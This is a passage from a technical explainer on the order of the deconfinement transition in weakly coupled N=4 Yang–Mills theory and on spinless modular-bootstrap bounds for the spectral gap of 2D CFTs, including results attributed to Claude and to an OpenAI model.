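The gap opens there, in another phase transition. This transition is even gentler than the one at T_H, because the free energies on the two sides differ only by terms in the cube and higher powers of the temperature difference. The third derivative of the free energy therefore jumps, and physicists call such a transition third-order.

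Between these two temperatures the theory would be in a phase that the free theory does not have, with eigenvalues spread unevenly over the whole circle. This phase would count as deconfined because its free energy is of order N². Aharony and colleagues call it mysterious and suggest that its dual would be a string theory dominated by "a strange new type of stable black hole".

### Negative b: one jump

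Now suppose b is negative, and let B = |b|, so that S = N²(m²u² − Bu⁴). Well below T_H, the first term dominates all the way to u = 1/2, and the only minimum is at u = 0. Closer to T_H, m² is smaller. Once it is below B/2, S rises at first as u increases, then falls towards the edge at u = 1/2, where the gap's contribution to S stops the fall and makes the edge a second minimum.

At the edge

S = N² (m²/4 − B/16).

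This is positive when the second minimum first appears, so the even spread at u = 0, where S = 0, still has the lower free energy. The two are equal when m² = B/4, which corresponds to the temperature

T_c = T_H − B/4K.

Above T_c the edge has the lower free energy, and u jumps from 0 to 1/2. (The 2003 paper prints B/2K here, but its own condition, m² = B/4, gives B/4K.) The slope of the free energy also jumps, so the transition is first-order.

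The even spread remains a local minimum up to T_H, so the cold phase can survive above T_c for a while, like water heated past its boiling point. Likewise, the hot phase can survive below T_c, down to the temperature where the second minimum disappears. The two sequences compare as follows.

| Temperature | If b is positive | If b is negative |
|---|---|---|
| T_H − B/2K | Cold phase, no change | A hot phase becomes possible, but with a higher free energy |
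| T_H − B/4K | Cold phase, no change | First-order transition: u jumps from 0 to 1/2 |
| T_H | Second-order transition: u starts to grow from 0 | The cold phase can no longer survive |
| T_H + B/2K | Third-order transition: u reaches 1/2 and the gap opens | Hot phase, no change |

If b were exactly zero, the next term in S, proportional to u⁶, would decide. Aharony and colleagues saw no reason to expect that.

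### The two cases at fixed energy

It is easier to see what b does physically if the energy of the system is fixed and the temperature is left to adjust. Near T_H the energy of the N=4 theory is

E = 1.5 N²u²/R,

so going from u = 0 to u = 1/2 always takes 0.375 N²/R, the latent heat of the free theory. Wherever S has a flat point between these values, whether a minimum or a maximum, the temperature is

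T = T_H + 2bu²/K.

In the free theory b is zero, and the temperature stays at T_H while the system absorbs all this energy. If b is positive, the temperature rises through a narrow range as the system absorbs the same 0.375 N²/R, so the change is continuous. The heat capacity in that range is about 7.8 N²/b, which is very large because b is small.

If b is negative, the temperature falls as the energy rises. These states are unstable in contact with a heat bath, like the small black hole in AdS, and they sit at the local maximum of S between the two minima. The formula for T also gives a quick check on T_c. Along the unstable states the temperature falls linearly from T_H to T_H − B/2K, so the usual equal-area rule for first-order transitions puts T_c exactly halfway between those two values.

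### Why b needs three loops

Physicists find S by adding up the effects of every field other than U. In a weakly interacting theory, this sum is a series of Feynman diagrams, drawings in which lines represent particles and the points where they meet represent interactions. The diagrams here have no loose ends because no particle enters or leaves the system.

Each particle of the N=4 theory is an N×N matrix with two colour labels, so a line in these diagrams is better drawn as a ribbon with one colour on each edge. At large N, the only diagrams that matter are those that fit on the surface of a ball without ribbons crossing. Such a diagram with L loops has L + 1 faces, each bordered by a closed colour line. If that line winds n times around the circle of imaginary time, it contributes a factor of u_n, the strength of the wave with n crests, which is proportional to the trace of U^n. The windings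 in a diagram must add up to zero, with opposite directions counted as opposite signs. Each extra loop also contributes a factor of λ.

These rules fix where every term in S can first appear:

| Loops | Power of λ | Faces | What the diagrams contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ⁰ | 2 | The free theory's u² term |
| 2 | λ¹ | 3 | A small correction to the u² term, and a coupling between u₂ and two factors of P |
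| 3 | λ² | 4 | The first u⁴ term |

Four factors of P, two winding one way and two the other, need four faces and therefore three loops. Two-loop diagrams have only three faces, and three single windings cannot add up to zero. The free theory has no u⁴ term, so it lies exactly on the border between the two cases, and no easier calculation could settle the matter. By the same count, a u⁶ term needs five loops and is of order λ⁴, so it hardly matters compared with b at weak coupling.

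The two-loop diagrams also affect b, indirectly. As the eigenvalues bunch at one point, the coupling between u₂ and P slightly raises the two-crest wave. With I for the strength of that coupling and A for the direct three-loop term, the relevant part of S is

N² [m²u² + m₂²|u₂|² + λI(u₂*P² + u₂P*²) + λ²Au⁴],

where a star marks the complex conjugate. The constant m₂² gives the cost of the two-crest wave, which is positive at T_H. The minimum over u₂ is at u₂ = −λIP²/m₂². Putting this back into S leaves

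b = (A − I²/m₂²) λ².

In the N=4 theory at zero coupling, m₂² is about 0.49 at T_H, so b is roughly (A − 2.05 I²)λ². Letting the eigenvalues adjust can only lower the free energy, so the two-loop part, the I² term, can only lower b, which favours a first-order transition. This argument doesn't fix the sign of the three-loop part A, so the order of the transition depends on whether A is larger or smaller than 2.05 I².

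The temperatures that matter all lie within a range of order λ² around T_H. Although b varies with temperature, it barely changes over this range, so its value at T_H is enough.

The interaction also shifts T_H, already at order λ, because it changes the energies of states with few particles. That shift does not determine b, which depends on states with about N² particles.

### Pure Yang–Mills theory, and why N=4 waited

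In 2005, the same five physicists published the three-loop calculation for pure Yang–Mills theory in three dimensions of space. They found a first-order transition, so b is negative for this theory. Keeping only the gluon terms in z(x) and solving z(x) = 1 gives x = 2 − √3 and a Hagedorn temperature for the free theory of T_H = 0.759/R, exactly twice the value for the N=4 theory.

Unlike in N=4, the interaction in pure Yang–Mills theory gets stronger at low energies. On a small enough sphere every particle has a high energy, so the interaction is weak and the calculation applies. A large sphere allows low energies, where the interaction is strong and this method fails. The 2005 result, a first-order transition on a small sphere, agrees with what physicists already believed about large volumes, where the transition also seems to be first-order.

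The calculation with gluons alone was not a safe guide to the N=4 theory, however. Aharony and colleagues had warned that the sign of b appears to depend on which particles a theory contains and how they interact. Since gluons contribute so little to z in the N=4 theory, that calculation leaves out nearly everything in the hot system.

Including the six scalars and four kinds of fermion makes the calculation much longer. In a theory with only gluons, the gluons interact three or four at a time. The added particles bring interactions of gluons with scalars, gluons with fermions, fermions with scalars, and scalars with each other. Every way of combining these interactions into a closed three-loop diagram is a separate contribution. On a sphere, each particle can be in any of an infinite series of vibration patterns, so each diagram is a sum over the patterns in all its loops. The terms in the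 sum include factors for how well the patterns overlap where the particles meet.

Many of these sums are infinite on their own. The infinities cancel in the total if the calculation cuts off all the sums consistently. The aim is to find the sign of a small number, and the finite error left by a careless cutoff could reverse it. Elia (2026), in *Claude resuelve dos problemas abiertos sobre agujeros negros*, attributes the long delay to the calculation's thousands of terms and to the careful control its divergences need. Neither difficulty requires a new idea. In 2003, Aharony and colleagues had already described the higher-order terms as "straightforward in principle but tedious in practice".

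The problem probably suited an AI agent in large part because the answer is one number, the rules for obtaining it were already published, and the main difficulty was applying them thousands of times without a mistake.

### Claude's value for b

Claude's answer, as EconoTimes quotes it from the preprint, is

b = −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ².

A separate Claude calculation by a different method gave the same result. At weak coupling, the N=4 theory therefore has one first-order transition, below the Hagedorn temperature, and lacks the phase with the strange stable black hole.

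The coefficient looks very small mainly because of how physicists define λ. Each loop in four dimensions typically brings a factor of 1/(16π²), about 1/158, which λ leaves out. Harmark and Wilhelm use the coupling g² = λ/(16π²) for the Hagedorn temperature T_H, and in terms of that coupling b is about −37g⁴. The corresponding coefficients in their series for T_H are 0.76, −4.4 and 37, so the size of b is not unusual.

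To see how far below T_H the transition falls, take λ = 0.1 and assume that the preprint defines b and λ as the 2003 paper does, which EconoTimes does not specify. Then

B = 1.48 × 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 1.48 × 10⁻⁵.

The formula for T_c gives the distance from T_H as a fraction of T_H:

(T_H − T_c)/T_H = B/(4KT_H) = 1.48 × 10⁻⁵/15.8 ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁷.

The transition is thus less than one part in a million below the Hagedorn temperature, T_H. For water boiling at 100 °C, the same fraction of the absolute temperature would be about 0.00035 degrees. The interaction also raises T_H from 0.37966/R to 0.38014/R, a shift more than a thousand times as large as the gap between the transition and T_H. A weak interaction therefore moves the transition to a higher temperature, even though it now happens below T_H.

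The distance grows as λ², but it is still small when λ reaches 1:

| λ | b | T_H × R | Distance of the transition below T_H, in parts per million | N at which the barrier equals T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0000148 | 0.3801 | 0.94 | 2,080 |
| 0.5 | −0.00037 | 0.3820 | 23 | 416 |
| 1 | −0.00148 | 0.3843 | 94 | 208 |

Although the distance is small, u still jumps from 0 to about 1/2 at the transition, and the jump in entropy and the latent heat are nearly the same as in the free theory. The barrier between the two phases, however, is small. At T_c it peaks at u = 0.35, with a height of N²B/64 in units of the temperature. The last column of the table gives the number of colours at which this height reaches one. With fewer colours, thermal fluctuations easily carry the system over the barrier, so it moves back and forth between the phases instead of staying in one.

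The sign of b also determines whether the gas, as it heats up, reaches T_H, the temperature at which vibrating strings of arbitrarily high energy dominate the partition function. If b were positive, there would be two continuous transitions and the gas would reach T_H. Because b is negative, the system changes phase at a lower temperature, so such strings never dominate in equilibrium, although at λ = 0.1 the gas gets to within a millionth of T_H.

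### Where the result applies

The result holds for infinite N and a theory on a sphere, both of which the N=4 theory needs to have a sharp transition. It also requires small λ, the restriction that matters most for the comparison with gravity. The value of b is the first term of a series in λ, and at larger λ the later terms, together with the u⁶ and higher terms, could in principle change the order of the transition. Hawking and Page's calculation applies at very large λ and also gives a first-order transition. Elia points out that this agreement does not prove that the transition is first-order at every coupling in between.

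## The modular bootstrap: using a symmetry to limit theories of gravity

Claude's second problem is how large the spectral gap of a two-dimensional CFT can be. In the dual theory of gravity, the gap is the energy of the lightest object that is more than a disturbance of spacetime. The method starts from a symmetry of the partition function and doesn't require Feynman diagrams or weak coupling. Its simplest version takes a few lines of calculus.

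### Black holes in three-dimensional gravity

In three spacetime dimensions, Einstein's equations completely fix the curvature of empty space, so there are no gravitational waves. A mass still changes the overall shape of the space around it. A circle drawn around the mass has a circumference of less than 2π times its radius, as on a paper cone.

With a negative cosmological constant there are also black holes, which physicists call BTZ black holes after Bañados, Teitelboim and Zanelli. For an object with energy E above that of empty AdS, the factor that governs clocks and rulers is

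f(r) = 1 + r²/L² − 8GE.

In five dimensions the mass term grows without limit towards the centre, so f reaches zero for any mass, however small. In three dimensions the mass term is the same everywhere, and f reaches zero only if 8GE is at least 1. The lightest black hole therefore has an energy of 1/(8G), and anything lighter is a particle at the tip of a cone.

Brown and Henneaux worked out the central charge of the dual CFT in 1986, a decade before anyone proposed holographic duality:

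c = 3L/2G.

In three dimensions G is a length, so c measures the size of the curved space relative to the length at which quantum effects of gravity become strong.

Each state of the CFT has a scaling dimension Δ, which determines how fast correlations between the corresponding operators weaken with distance. If space is a circle, Δ is also the state's energy above that of the vacuum, the lowest-energy state. In AdS this energy is Δ/L. The lightest black hole then has Δ = L/(8G), which equals c/12.

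Every two-dimensional CFT has an infinite set of symmetries, called Virasoro symmetries, that group its states into towers. The lowest state in a tower is a primary, and the rest are its descendants. *A Universal Inequality for CFT and Quantum Gravity* (Hellerman 2009) describes a primary in gravity as an object at rest, and its descendants as the same object in motion, with ripples at the edge of spacetime, or both. The vacuum also has descendants, which consist of ripples alone and start at dimension 2. The spectral gap Δ₁ is the dimension of the lowest primary other than the vacuum.

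A theory of "pure" gravity would contain only ripples and black holes, so its gap would be about c/12. Nobody knows whether such a theory exists. Hartman, Mazáč and Rastelli (2019) note in *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* that all the known consistent theories of three-dimensional gravity come from string theory. Hellerman points out that the familiar examples have many primaries at low dimensions. An upper bound on the gap clearly below c/12 would rule out pure gravity, while a bound close to c/12 would show that pure gravity, if it exists, has about the largest gap possible.

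### Swapping the two circles of a torus

Put the CFT on a circle of length 2π. Its energies are then Δ − c/12, because the vacuum on a circle has the negative energy −c/12. On this scale, zero energy is where black holes begin. With β for the inverse temperature, the partition function is

Z(β) = Σ e^(−β(Δ − c/12)).

As in the Hawking–Page calculation, a hot system behaves as if time ran around a circle of length β. Space is also a circle, and the two together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Nothing about the torus itself marks one circle as time and the other as space. Calling the circle of length β "space" and the circle of length 2π "time" must therefore give the same Z. A CFT looks the same at every scale, so one can then enlarge the whole torus by 2π/β. The space circle gets back its length of 2π, and the time circle now has length 4π²/β. Hence

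Z(β) = Z(4π²/β).

The simplest bootstrap uses this part of modular invariance, which equates Z at a low temperature, where a few light states dominate, with Z at a high temperature, where heavy states dominate. The light states therefore constrain the heavy ones.

In AdS, the swap exchanges the gas with the black hole. In the gas phase, the space circle shrinks to a point at the centre, while in the black hole phase the time circle shrinks instead. The two phases have equal free energy when the circles have equal length, at β = 2π. The Hawking–Page transition of three-dimensional gravity occurs there, and the symmetry alone fixes its temperature.

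The swap also counts the microscopic arrangements of a black hole. At very low temperature only the vacuum matters, and Z is about e^(βc/12). At very high temperature Z must then be about e^(π²c/(3β)), and ordinary thermodynamics turns this into an entropy of

S = 2π √((c/3)(Δ − c/12)).

This result is known as Cardy's formula. For a BTZ black hole, whose horizon is a circle of length 2πL√(12Δ/c − 1), the Bekenstein–Hawking formula A/4G gives the same expression. The agreement was one of the best reasons to trust the duality in three dimensions. But Hellerman objected that Cardy's formula holds only at sufficiently high energy, without specifying how high, so no finite list of energy levels could contradict it. He wanted a statement about the lightest state alone.

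### The bootstrap argument

Hellerman looked at the midpoint, β = 2π, instead of the two extremes. If we write β as 2πe^s, the swap changes s to −s, so Z is a symmetric function of s. A smooth symmetric curve is flat at its centre, and all its higher odd derivatives are zero there too.

A state of energy E contributes e^(−w) to Z at the midpoint, with w = 2πE. Taking derivatives with respect to s gives the conditions

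Σ w e^(−w) = 0 and Σ (w³ − 3w² + w) e^(−w) = 0,

where both sums run over all states. In the first condition, the vacuum's negative energy has to balance the positive energies of heavy states. The second condition gives more weight to very heavy states, so if all the states that balance the vacuum were too heavy, they would satisfy the first condition and violate the second.

To make this precise, let w₀ = −πc/6 be the value of w for the vacuum. Multiply the first condition by w₀² − 3w₀ + 1 and subtract it from the second. The result is

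Σ w (w − w₀)(w + w₀ − 3) e^(−w) = 0.

The vacuum now contributes nothing. Every other state contributes with a definite sign that depends only on its dimension:

| Dimension Δ | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 0 (vacuum) | zero |
| between 0 and c/12 | positive |
| between c/12 and c/6 + 3/(2π) | negative |
| above c/6 + 3/(2π) | positive |

If the lowest excited state lay above c/6 + 3/(2π), or about c/6 + 0.477, every excited state would contribute a positive amount. Positive amounts cannot add up to zero, so the lowest excited state must lie at or below this value.

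The argument works even if we don't know the theory. It requires only that the number of states at each energy is never negative, which holds in any consistent quantum theory, and that the swap leaves Z unchanged.

In this form, the bound is not much use for gravity. Every theory has a descendant of the vacuum at dimension 2, which automatically satisfies the bound once c is above 9.135. Hellerman therefore repeated the argument for primaries alone.

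### Hellerman's bound at c = 12

When c is above 1, all primaries except the vacuum have towers of the same shape, as long as the theory has no additional symmetries of a certain kind. It is therefore possible to divide the towers out of Z. Collier, Lin and Yin (2016), in *Modular Bootstrap Revisited*, do this in a way that keeps the arithmetic short and leads to the same bound. They work with

√β [e^(aβ)(1 − e^(−β))² + Σ e^(−β(Δ − a))], a = (c − 1)/12,

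where the sum now includes only primaries other than the vacuum. The squared factor appears because the vacuum's tower lacks some states: empty space in motion is still just empty space. The factor √β keeps the whole expression symmetric under the swap.

Take c = 12, so that a = 11/12, and let w = 2π(Δ − 11/12). The first and third derivatives at β = 2π give each primary the weights

w − 1/2 and w³ − (9/2)w² + (13/4)w − 1/8,

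both times e^(−w). For the vacuum, w is −5.760, and the two weights come to −6.260 and −359.18. The small terms from the squared factor change these by less than one part in 10,000. Subtracting 57.38 times the first condition from the second removes the vacuum. What remains for each primary is e^(−w) times

P = w³ − 4.5w² − 54.13w + 28.57.

| Δ | w | P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.62 | +121 |
| 1.0 | 0.52 | −0.9 |
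| 1.5 | 3.67 | −181 |
| 2.0 | 6.81 | −233 |
| 2.5 | 9.95 | +29 |
| 3.0 | 13.09 | +792 |

P last changes sign at w = 9.751, or Δ = 2.469, and is positive above that. A theory with c = 12 and a gap above 2.469 would again have only positive terms, so no such theory exists.

For other values of c the same steps lead to a different cubic equation. Hellerman shows that its largest root always lies below

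Δ₁ < c/6 + 0.4737,

which at c = 12 gives 2.474, just above the exact root. The constant is the large-c value of the root minus c/6, and works out as 2/π − 1/6 + 2/(e^(2π) − 1).

In gravitational terms, the lightest new object in any such theory has a mass of at most 1/(4G) + 0.474/L. For large L this bound approaches 1/(4G), which is twice the energy of the lightest black hole and equal to the energy of the black hole that forms at the Hawking–Page transition. The match with the transition makes sense because in ordinary gravity those black holes are the states that balance the vacuum at β = 2π. Hellerman could find no gravitational argument that predicts this coefficient. General relativity gives the mass of the smallest black holes, but for objects that small the quantum corrections may be as large as the mass.

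He also left open whether the bound was the best possible. His proof uses two of infinitely many conditions, and the familiar examples of the duality have gaps far below c/6.

### More derivatives

The next step is to use more of the odd derivatives. Each one gives every primary another polynomial weight. If some linear combination of these weights is positive at the vacuum and never negative above a dimension Δ*, the gap must be below Δ*. A computer can search for the combination with the lowest Δ* using linear programming.

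Friedan and Keller did this in *Constraints on 2d CFT partition functions* (2013), with derivatives up to the 23rd. The bounds improved at moderate c. At large c, though, any fixed number of derivatives again gives c/6 plus a constant, so the extra derivatives seemed not to help for weakly quantum gravity.

Collier and colleagues found that this conclusion depends on the order of two limits. If the number of derivatives stays fixed while c grows, the slope of the bound returns to 1/6. If the number of derivatives goes to infinity first, at each value of c, the slope keeps falling as c increases. Their numerical results suggested a final slope between 1/9 and 1/12. They could not narrow this range because the bound needs many more derivatives to converge at larger c. *Bootstrapping the Spectral Function* (2017) gives a central charge of order 100 as the limit of these computations.

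In 2019 Afkhami-Jeddi, Hartman and Tajdini pushed the numerics much further in *Fast Conformal Bootstrap and Constraints on 3d Gravity*. According to Hartman, Mazáč and Rastelli, the useful range extended to c of about 2,000, and extrapolating from there gave a gap of at most c/9.08, which physicists usually round to c/9.1. This extrapolation was not a proof, and the numerical bounds were weak for c beyond about 2,000. Ten years after Hellerman's paper, his c/6 was still the strongest bound proved for very large c.

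At large c, this method also cannot prove a bound below (c − 1)/12. Adding the vacuum's contribution to Z to a copy of it with the two circles swapped gives a total that is symmetric under the swap. In this limit, the copy is a sum over states with positive weights, spread continuously over all dimensions above (c − 1)/12. No real CFT of the required kind has a continuous spectrum, but the derivative conditions allow continuous spectra as well as discrete ones. This example satisfies all the conditions, so no combination of derivatives can exclude it, as a bound below (c − 1)/12 would. The best slope therefore had to be at least 1/12.

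### The link to sphere packing

Hartman and colleagues made progress without a computer by noticing that mathematicians had been working on nearly the same problem, sphere packing, which asks how densely identical balls can fill a space of d dimensions. In the plane, the answer is a honeycomb arrangement. In three dimensions, it is the way grocers stack oranges, which Kepler conjectured and Hales proved in 1998 using a great deal of computer time.

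For most other dimensions, mathematicians have only upper limits on the density, and many of the best come from a method of Cohn and Elkies. It starts with the list of all distances between the centres of the balls. If the arrangement repeats, a theorem called Poisson summation relates the sum of a function over these distances to a sum of its Fourier transform. Cohn and Elkies look for a function that is never positive beyond the smallest allowed distance and whose Fourier transform is never negative. Any such function gives an upper limit on the density. The proof has the same structure as Hellerman's, in that it assumes no distance is shorter than some value and then uses the signs of the terms to derive the limit.

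For CFTs with a larger symmetry group, called U(1)^c, the correspondence is direct.

| Sphere packing in d dimensions | Spinless bootstrap with U(1)^c symmetry, c = d/2 |
|---|---|
| Distance r between two centres | Primary of dimension r²/2 |
| Distance of a centre from itself, r = 0 | Vacuum |
| Shortest distance between centres | Spectral gap |
| Fourier transform | Swap of the two circles |
| Upper limit on density | Upper bound on the gap |

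The case that matters for gravity has only Virasoro symmetry. The swap still acts as a Fourier transform in this case, but in two dimensions whatever the value of c. The two problems are no longer the same, although a function built for one can often be used in the other.

In 2016 Viazovska had already found the ideal function for d = 8, which proves that a highly symmetrical arrangement called the E₈ lattice is the densest packing. She and four colleagues soon did the same for d = 24 and the Leech lattice. Also in 2016, Mazáč, working on a different bootstrap problem, independently constructed functions that turned out to be equivalent. In the table, d = 8 and d = 24 correspond to c = 4 and c = 12. The shortest distances in the two lattices are √2 and 2, which give gaps of 1 and 2. These are the exact limits of the spinless bootstrap at those two central charges, for Virasoro symmetry as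 well. At c = 12, Hellerman's bound of 2.469 was therefore about 23% too high, and a numerical search with 2,000 terms had already brought the bound down to within 10⁻³⁰ of 2.

The same functions also give upper bounds on the gap at other values of c, though not optimal ones. Hartman and colleagues used them to prove that the gap is at most c/8 + 1/2 for every c above 12, and an improved function gave them a bound of c/8.503 at large c. This was the first proof to lower Hellerman's slope.

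| Work | Gap at large c is at most | Relative to the lightest black hole | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellerman, 2009 | c/6 | 2.00 | Proof |
| Friedan and Keller, 2013 | c/6, for any fixed number of derivatives | 2.00 | Numerics |
| Collier and colleagues, 2016 | Between c/12 and c/9 | 1.00 to 1.33 | Extrapolation |
| Afkhami-Jeddi, Hartman and Tajdini, 2019 | c/9.1 | 1.32 | Extrapolation |
| Hartman and colleagues, 2019 | c/8.503 | 1.41 | Proof |

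The last two rows were still the best available in October 2026.

### What ignoring spin gives up

All of these large-c bounds come from the spinless modular bootstrap, except for part of the work by Collier and colleagues. Anthropic reports that Claude found the exact limit of this spinless version. A state on a circle has both an energy and a momentum, and the momentum is its spin. The full partition function depends on two variables, one for energy and one for spin. The spinless version sets the spin variable to zero, which leaves Z(β) and the swap.

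Besides the swap, the modular symmetries include a twist, which consists of cutting the torus open, giving one end a full turn and gluing it back together. Invariance under this twist means that all spins are whole numbers. The spinless bootstrap drops that requirement, so its bounds also have to allow for lists of energies that no actual CFT could have. *High-dimensional sphere packing and the modular bootstrap* (2020) explains that these bounds hold even for theories that are symmetric only under the swap. A spinless bound is therefore valid for all actual CFTs, but it may be higher than necessary.

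How much higher depends on c. *The Geometry of the Modular Bootstrap* (2023) shows that requiring whole-number spins clearly tightens the limits on the partition function at c = 12 but makes little difference at c = 100. Collier and colleagues computed bounds on the gap with and without spin, but at large c their numerical precision was too low to show any difference in slope. This is some evidence that spin matters little in the limit relevant to gravity, though they could have missed a small difference.

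A bound that ignores spin guarantees a primary below a certain dimension but does not determine that primary's spin. By including spin, Collier and colleagues proved, among other more specific results, a bound on the twist, which is the dimension minus the spin. In every CFT of this kind, some primary has a twist of at most (c − 1)/12, or a set of primaries has twists that come arbitrarily close to it. This value is almost exactly the black hole threshold, but the result does not settle the question of the gap, because a primary with a low twist can have a very high spin and hence a very high energy.

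These bounds also leave out the requirement that a theory have a whole number of states at each energy. The bootstrap requires only that the number not be negative, so it allows fractions such as one half. *Improving Modular Bootstrap Bounds with Integrality* (2023) adds this requirement and lowers the bound at c = 1.01 from 0.5017 to 0.5008. The improvement is already less than 0.00001 at c = 3.

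### Why many physicists expected c/12

For years, many physicists believed that the true limit on the gap would be c/12, the black hole threshold, which is well below the extrapolated c/9.1. In *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics*, Perlmutter traces this belief to the argument that every theory of gravity in three-dimensional AdS has BTZ black holes, which begin at c/12, so the CFT must have primaries from there upwards.

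He doubts the argument because it assumes that every CFT with a large c has a dual that looks like ordinary gravity, and some highly structured CFTs may not. Theories with U(1)^c symmetry illustrate the problem. Mathematicians can average over an entire family of them, and the typical gap is about c/17.1, the same number that a gravity-like calculation gives. The best proven upper bound, c/9.797, is almost twice as high. A gravity calculation may therefore describe the typical theory correctly but miss the exceptional one with the largest gap, which a bound on all theories must include.

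Perlmutter's own result adds the assumption that black holes' energy levels are spaced irregularly, like the eigenvalues of a large random matrix, as in most chaotic quantum systems. For CFTs with this property, he proves that the gap exceeds (c − 1)/12 by at most an amount that grows more slowly than c, with at most one exceptional value at each large c. This recovers the slope of 1/12 for theories that behave like ordinary gravity. For CFTs in general, the best slope that the spinless method could prove was known only to lie between 1/12 and 1/8.503.

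## The exact limit of the simplest modular bootstrap

Claude's second result settles how strong a bound the spinless bootstrap can prove. Anthropic states the result without a number or a range of c in the summary of its post. The important case still open in autumn 2026 was a CFT with only Virasoro symmetry and a very large c, which is the case that matters for gravity. The best provable bound on the gap in that case was known to lie between 0.083c (c/12) and 0.118c (c/8.503). If the 2019 extrapolation was sound, the exact value should be close to 0.110c (c/9.08).

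Hellerman introduced the method in 2009, and the question of whether his bound was the best possible remained open for 17 years. Finding the exact limit is harder than finding a good bound because it requires two proofs. The first shows that no theory can have a gap above some value. The second shows that no use of the method can prove a smaller upper bound.

### Both proofs in a case small enough for pen and paper

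The simplest example is the U(1)^c bootstrap at c = 1/2. This bootstrap corresponds to sphere packing in d = 2c dimensions, so here d = 1 and the spheres are rods on a line. No CFT has U(1)^(1/2) symmetry, but the equations still make sense.

A state of dimension Δ corresponds to a distance r = √(2Δ), with the vacuum at r = 0. With t = β/2π, the swap of the two circles requires

Σ e^(−πr²/t) = √t Σ e^(−πr²t),

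where both sums run over all states. The Fourier transform of the bell curve e^(−πr²t) is e^(−πr²/t)/√t, so the rule says that the sum of a bell curve over the states equals the sum of its Fourier transform. Since one can build almost any symmetric function f out of bell curves, the same holds in general:

Σ f(r) = Σ f̂(r).

Now suppose that every state except the vacuum lies at a distance of at least R. Let f be a triangle that falls from 1 at r = 0 to 0 at r = R and stays at 0 from there on. Only the vacuum contributes to the left side, which is therefore 1. The Fourier transform of the triangle is

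f̂(r) = R (sin πRr / πRr)²,

which is never negative and equals R at r = 0. The right side is then at least R. So R is at most 1, and the gap R²/2 is at most 1/2.

The second proof uses a list with one state at every whole number, positive, negative and zero. This list obeys the swap exactly, by an identity that Jacobi knew in the 1820s. For example, the sum of bell curves is 1.00373 at t = 2 and 1.41950 at t = 1/2, and the ratio is √2, as the swap requires. The lowest state above r = 0 is at r = 1, so the gap is 1/2. Any argument that uses only the swap and the positivity of the numbers of states also applies to this list, so it cannot prove a bound below 1/2. The limit of the method at c = 1/2 is therefore exactly 1/2.

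At R = 1 the function f̂ is zero at r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is where the list has its states. This must happen whenever the two bounds meet, because a state anywhere else would add a positive amount to a sum that cannot be any larger. Someone who guesses the right function can therefore read the energies of the matching list from its zeros, and a correct guess of the list shows where the function must vanish.

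### The same problem with Virasoro symmetry

Rastelli, a co-author of the 2019 paper on sphere packing, gives the general form of the first proof in conference slides. The proof needs a linear functional, a rule that turns each primary's term in the swap equation into a number and respects addition. As in the computer searches, the number must be positive for the vacuum and never negative above the proposed bound.

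Hellerman's combination of two derivatives was one such functional. The other proof requires a list of primaries that obeys the swap, with positive weights and a lowest dimension Δ₀. The list need not belong to a real CFT. Given such a list, no functional can prove a bound below Δ₀, because applying it to the list would have to give both zero and a positive number.

With only Virasoro symmetry, the natural distance is r² = 2(Δ − (c − 1)/12), and the swap acts as a Fourier transform in the plane. Black holes begin at r = 0. The vacuum has Δ = 0 and hence

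r² = −(c − 1)/6,

so its distance is an imaginary number. This is the main difference from sphere packing. As c grows in the U(1)^c problem, the number of dimensions grows and the vacuum stays at r = 0. In the Virasoro problem the number of dimensions remains two, but the vacuum moves ever further along the imaginary axis. A function that gently oscillates at real distances can be enormous at imaginary ones, just as cos r turns into the exponentially growing cosh r. The ideal function has to have the right sign at every real distance beyond the gap and also at this one remote imaginary point.

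Nobody had such a function for large c. The computer searches gave only numerical bounds, for one value of c at a time, and the explicit functions that Hartman and colleagues took from sphere packing are ideal only at c = 4 and c = 12.

Researchers had made less progress on the other proof. Their best example at large c was still the vacuum plus its swapped copy, which left the whole interval from c/12 to c/8.503 open. The following table shows what was known before Claude's result.

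| Case | Proven upper bound on the gap | The method cannot go below | Source of the second value |
|---|---|---|---|
| U(1)^c, c = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Whole numbers on a line |
| Virasoro, c = 4 | 1 | 1 | E₈ lattice |
| Virasoro, c = 12 | 2 | 2 | Leech lattice |
| U(1)^c, large c | c/9.870 | c/9.870 | Proof that no function does better |
| Virasoro, large c | c/8.503 | c/12 | Vacuum plus its swapped copy |

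### How an OpenAI model solved the sphere packing version

The result in the fourth row of the table was only three months old. According to Murtagh's *OpenAI cracks the hidden math*, OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026 that its then unreleased model Astra had made an advance in sphere packing. The proof is the first chapter of OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*. It is separate from Claude's result and concerns a different symmetry, but it has the same two-sided form and shows what closing such a gap at large c can involve.

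In this problem, the bound comes from a function g in d dimensions that vanishes at the origin, is never negative beyond some radius, and has Fourier transform −g. A smaller radius gives a better bound.

The proof that no function can do better starts from the fact that the value of a Fourier transform at the centre is the total integral of the original function. Here that value is zero, so the positive and negative parts of g have equal size. The negative part is therefore exactly half of the integral of g's absolute value, which serves as the function's mass in OpenAI's proof. All of this negative half must lie inside the radius, because g is never negative outside it.

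The model then proved that this is impossible. If k is less than 1/π, the ball of radius k√d contains only an exponentially small share of the mass of any such function in high dimensions. The ball must contain half of the mass, so its radius must be at least about √d/π. This result is related to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle because it limits how much a function and its Fourier transform can both concentrate near the centre.

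The proof gets the estimate by writing g as a function of the logarithm of the radius. Stretching a function compresses its Fourier transform, so in this variable the transform becomes a reflection together with a known factor. Because g is minus its own transform, the reflection gives a strong condition on g alone. The proof applies this condition to a complex function on a strip. The total mass limits the function's size on one edge, the reflection limits it on the other, and a standard principle of complex analysis limits it in between. Close to the first edge, the exponent of the bound has the sign of log(π²k²), which changes from negative to positive exactly at k = 1/π. For k = 0.30 the logarithm is −0.12, and the mass inside the ball shrinks exponentially as d grows. For k = 0.33 it is +0.07, and the argument gives no useful bound.

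For the upper bound, the model modified the bell curve, again in the logarithmic description, until it had functions whose sign condition starts at a radius only slightly above √d/π. With d = 2c and Δ = r²/2, the two radii give

Δ₁ ≈ c/π² ≈ c/9.870

as the exact large-c limit of the spinless bootstrap with U(1)^c symmetry.

This second half of the U(1)^c argument shows directly that no better function exists, which is enough without producing a list of states that obeys the swap. Claude's proof for the Virasoro case could in principle have either produced such a list or ruled out a better function directly.

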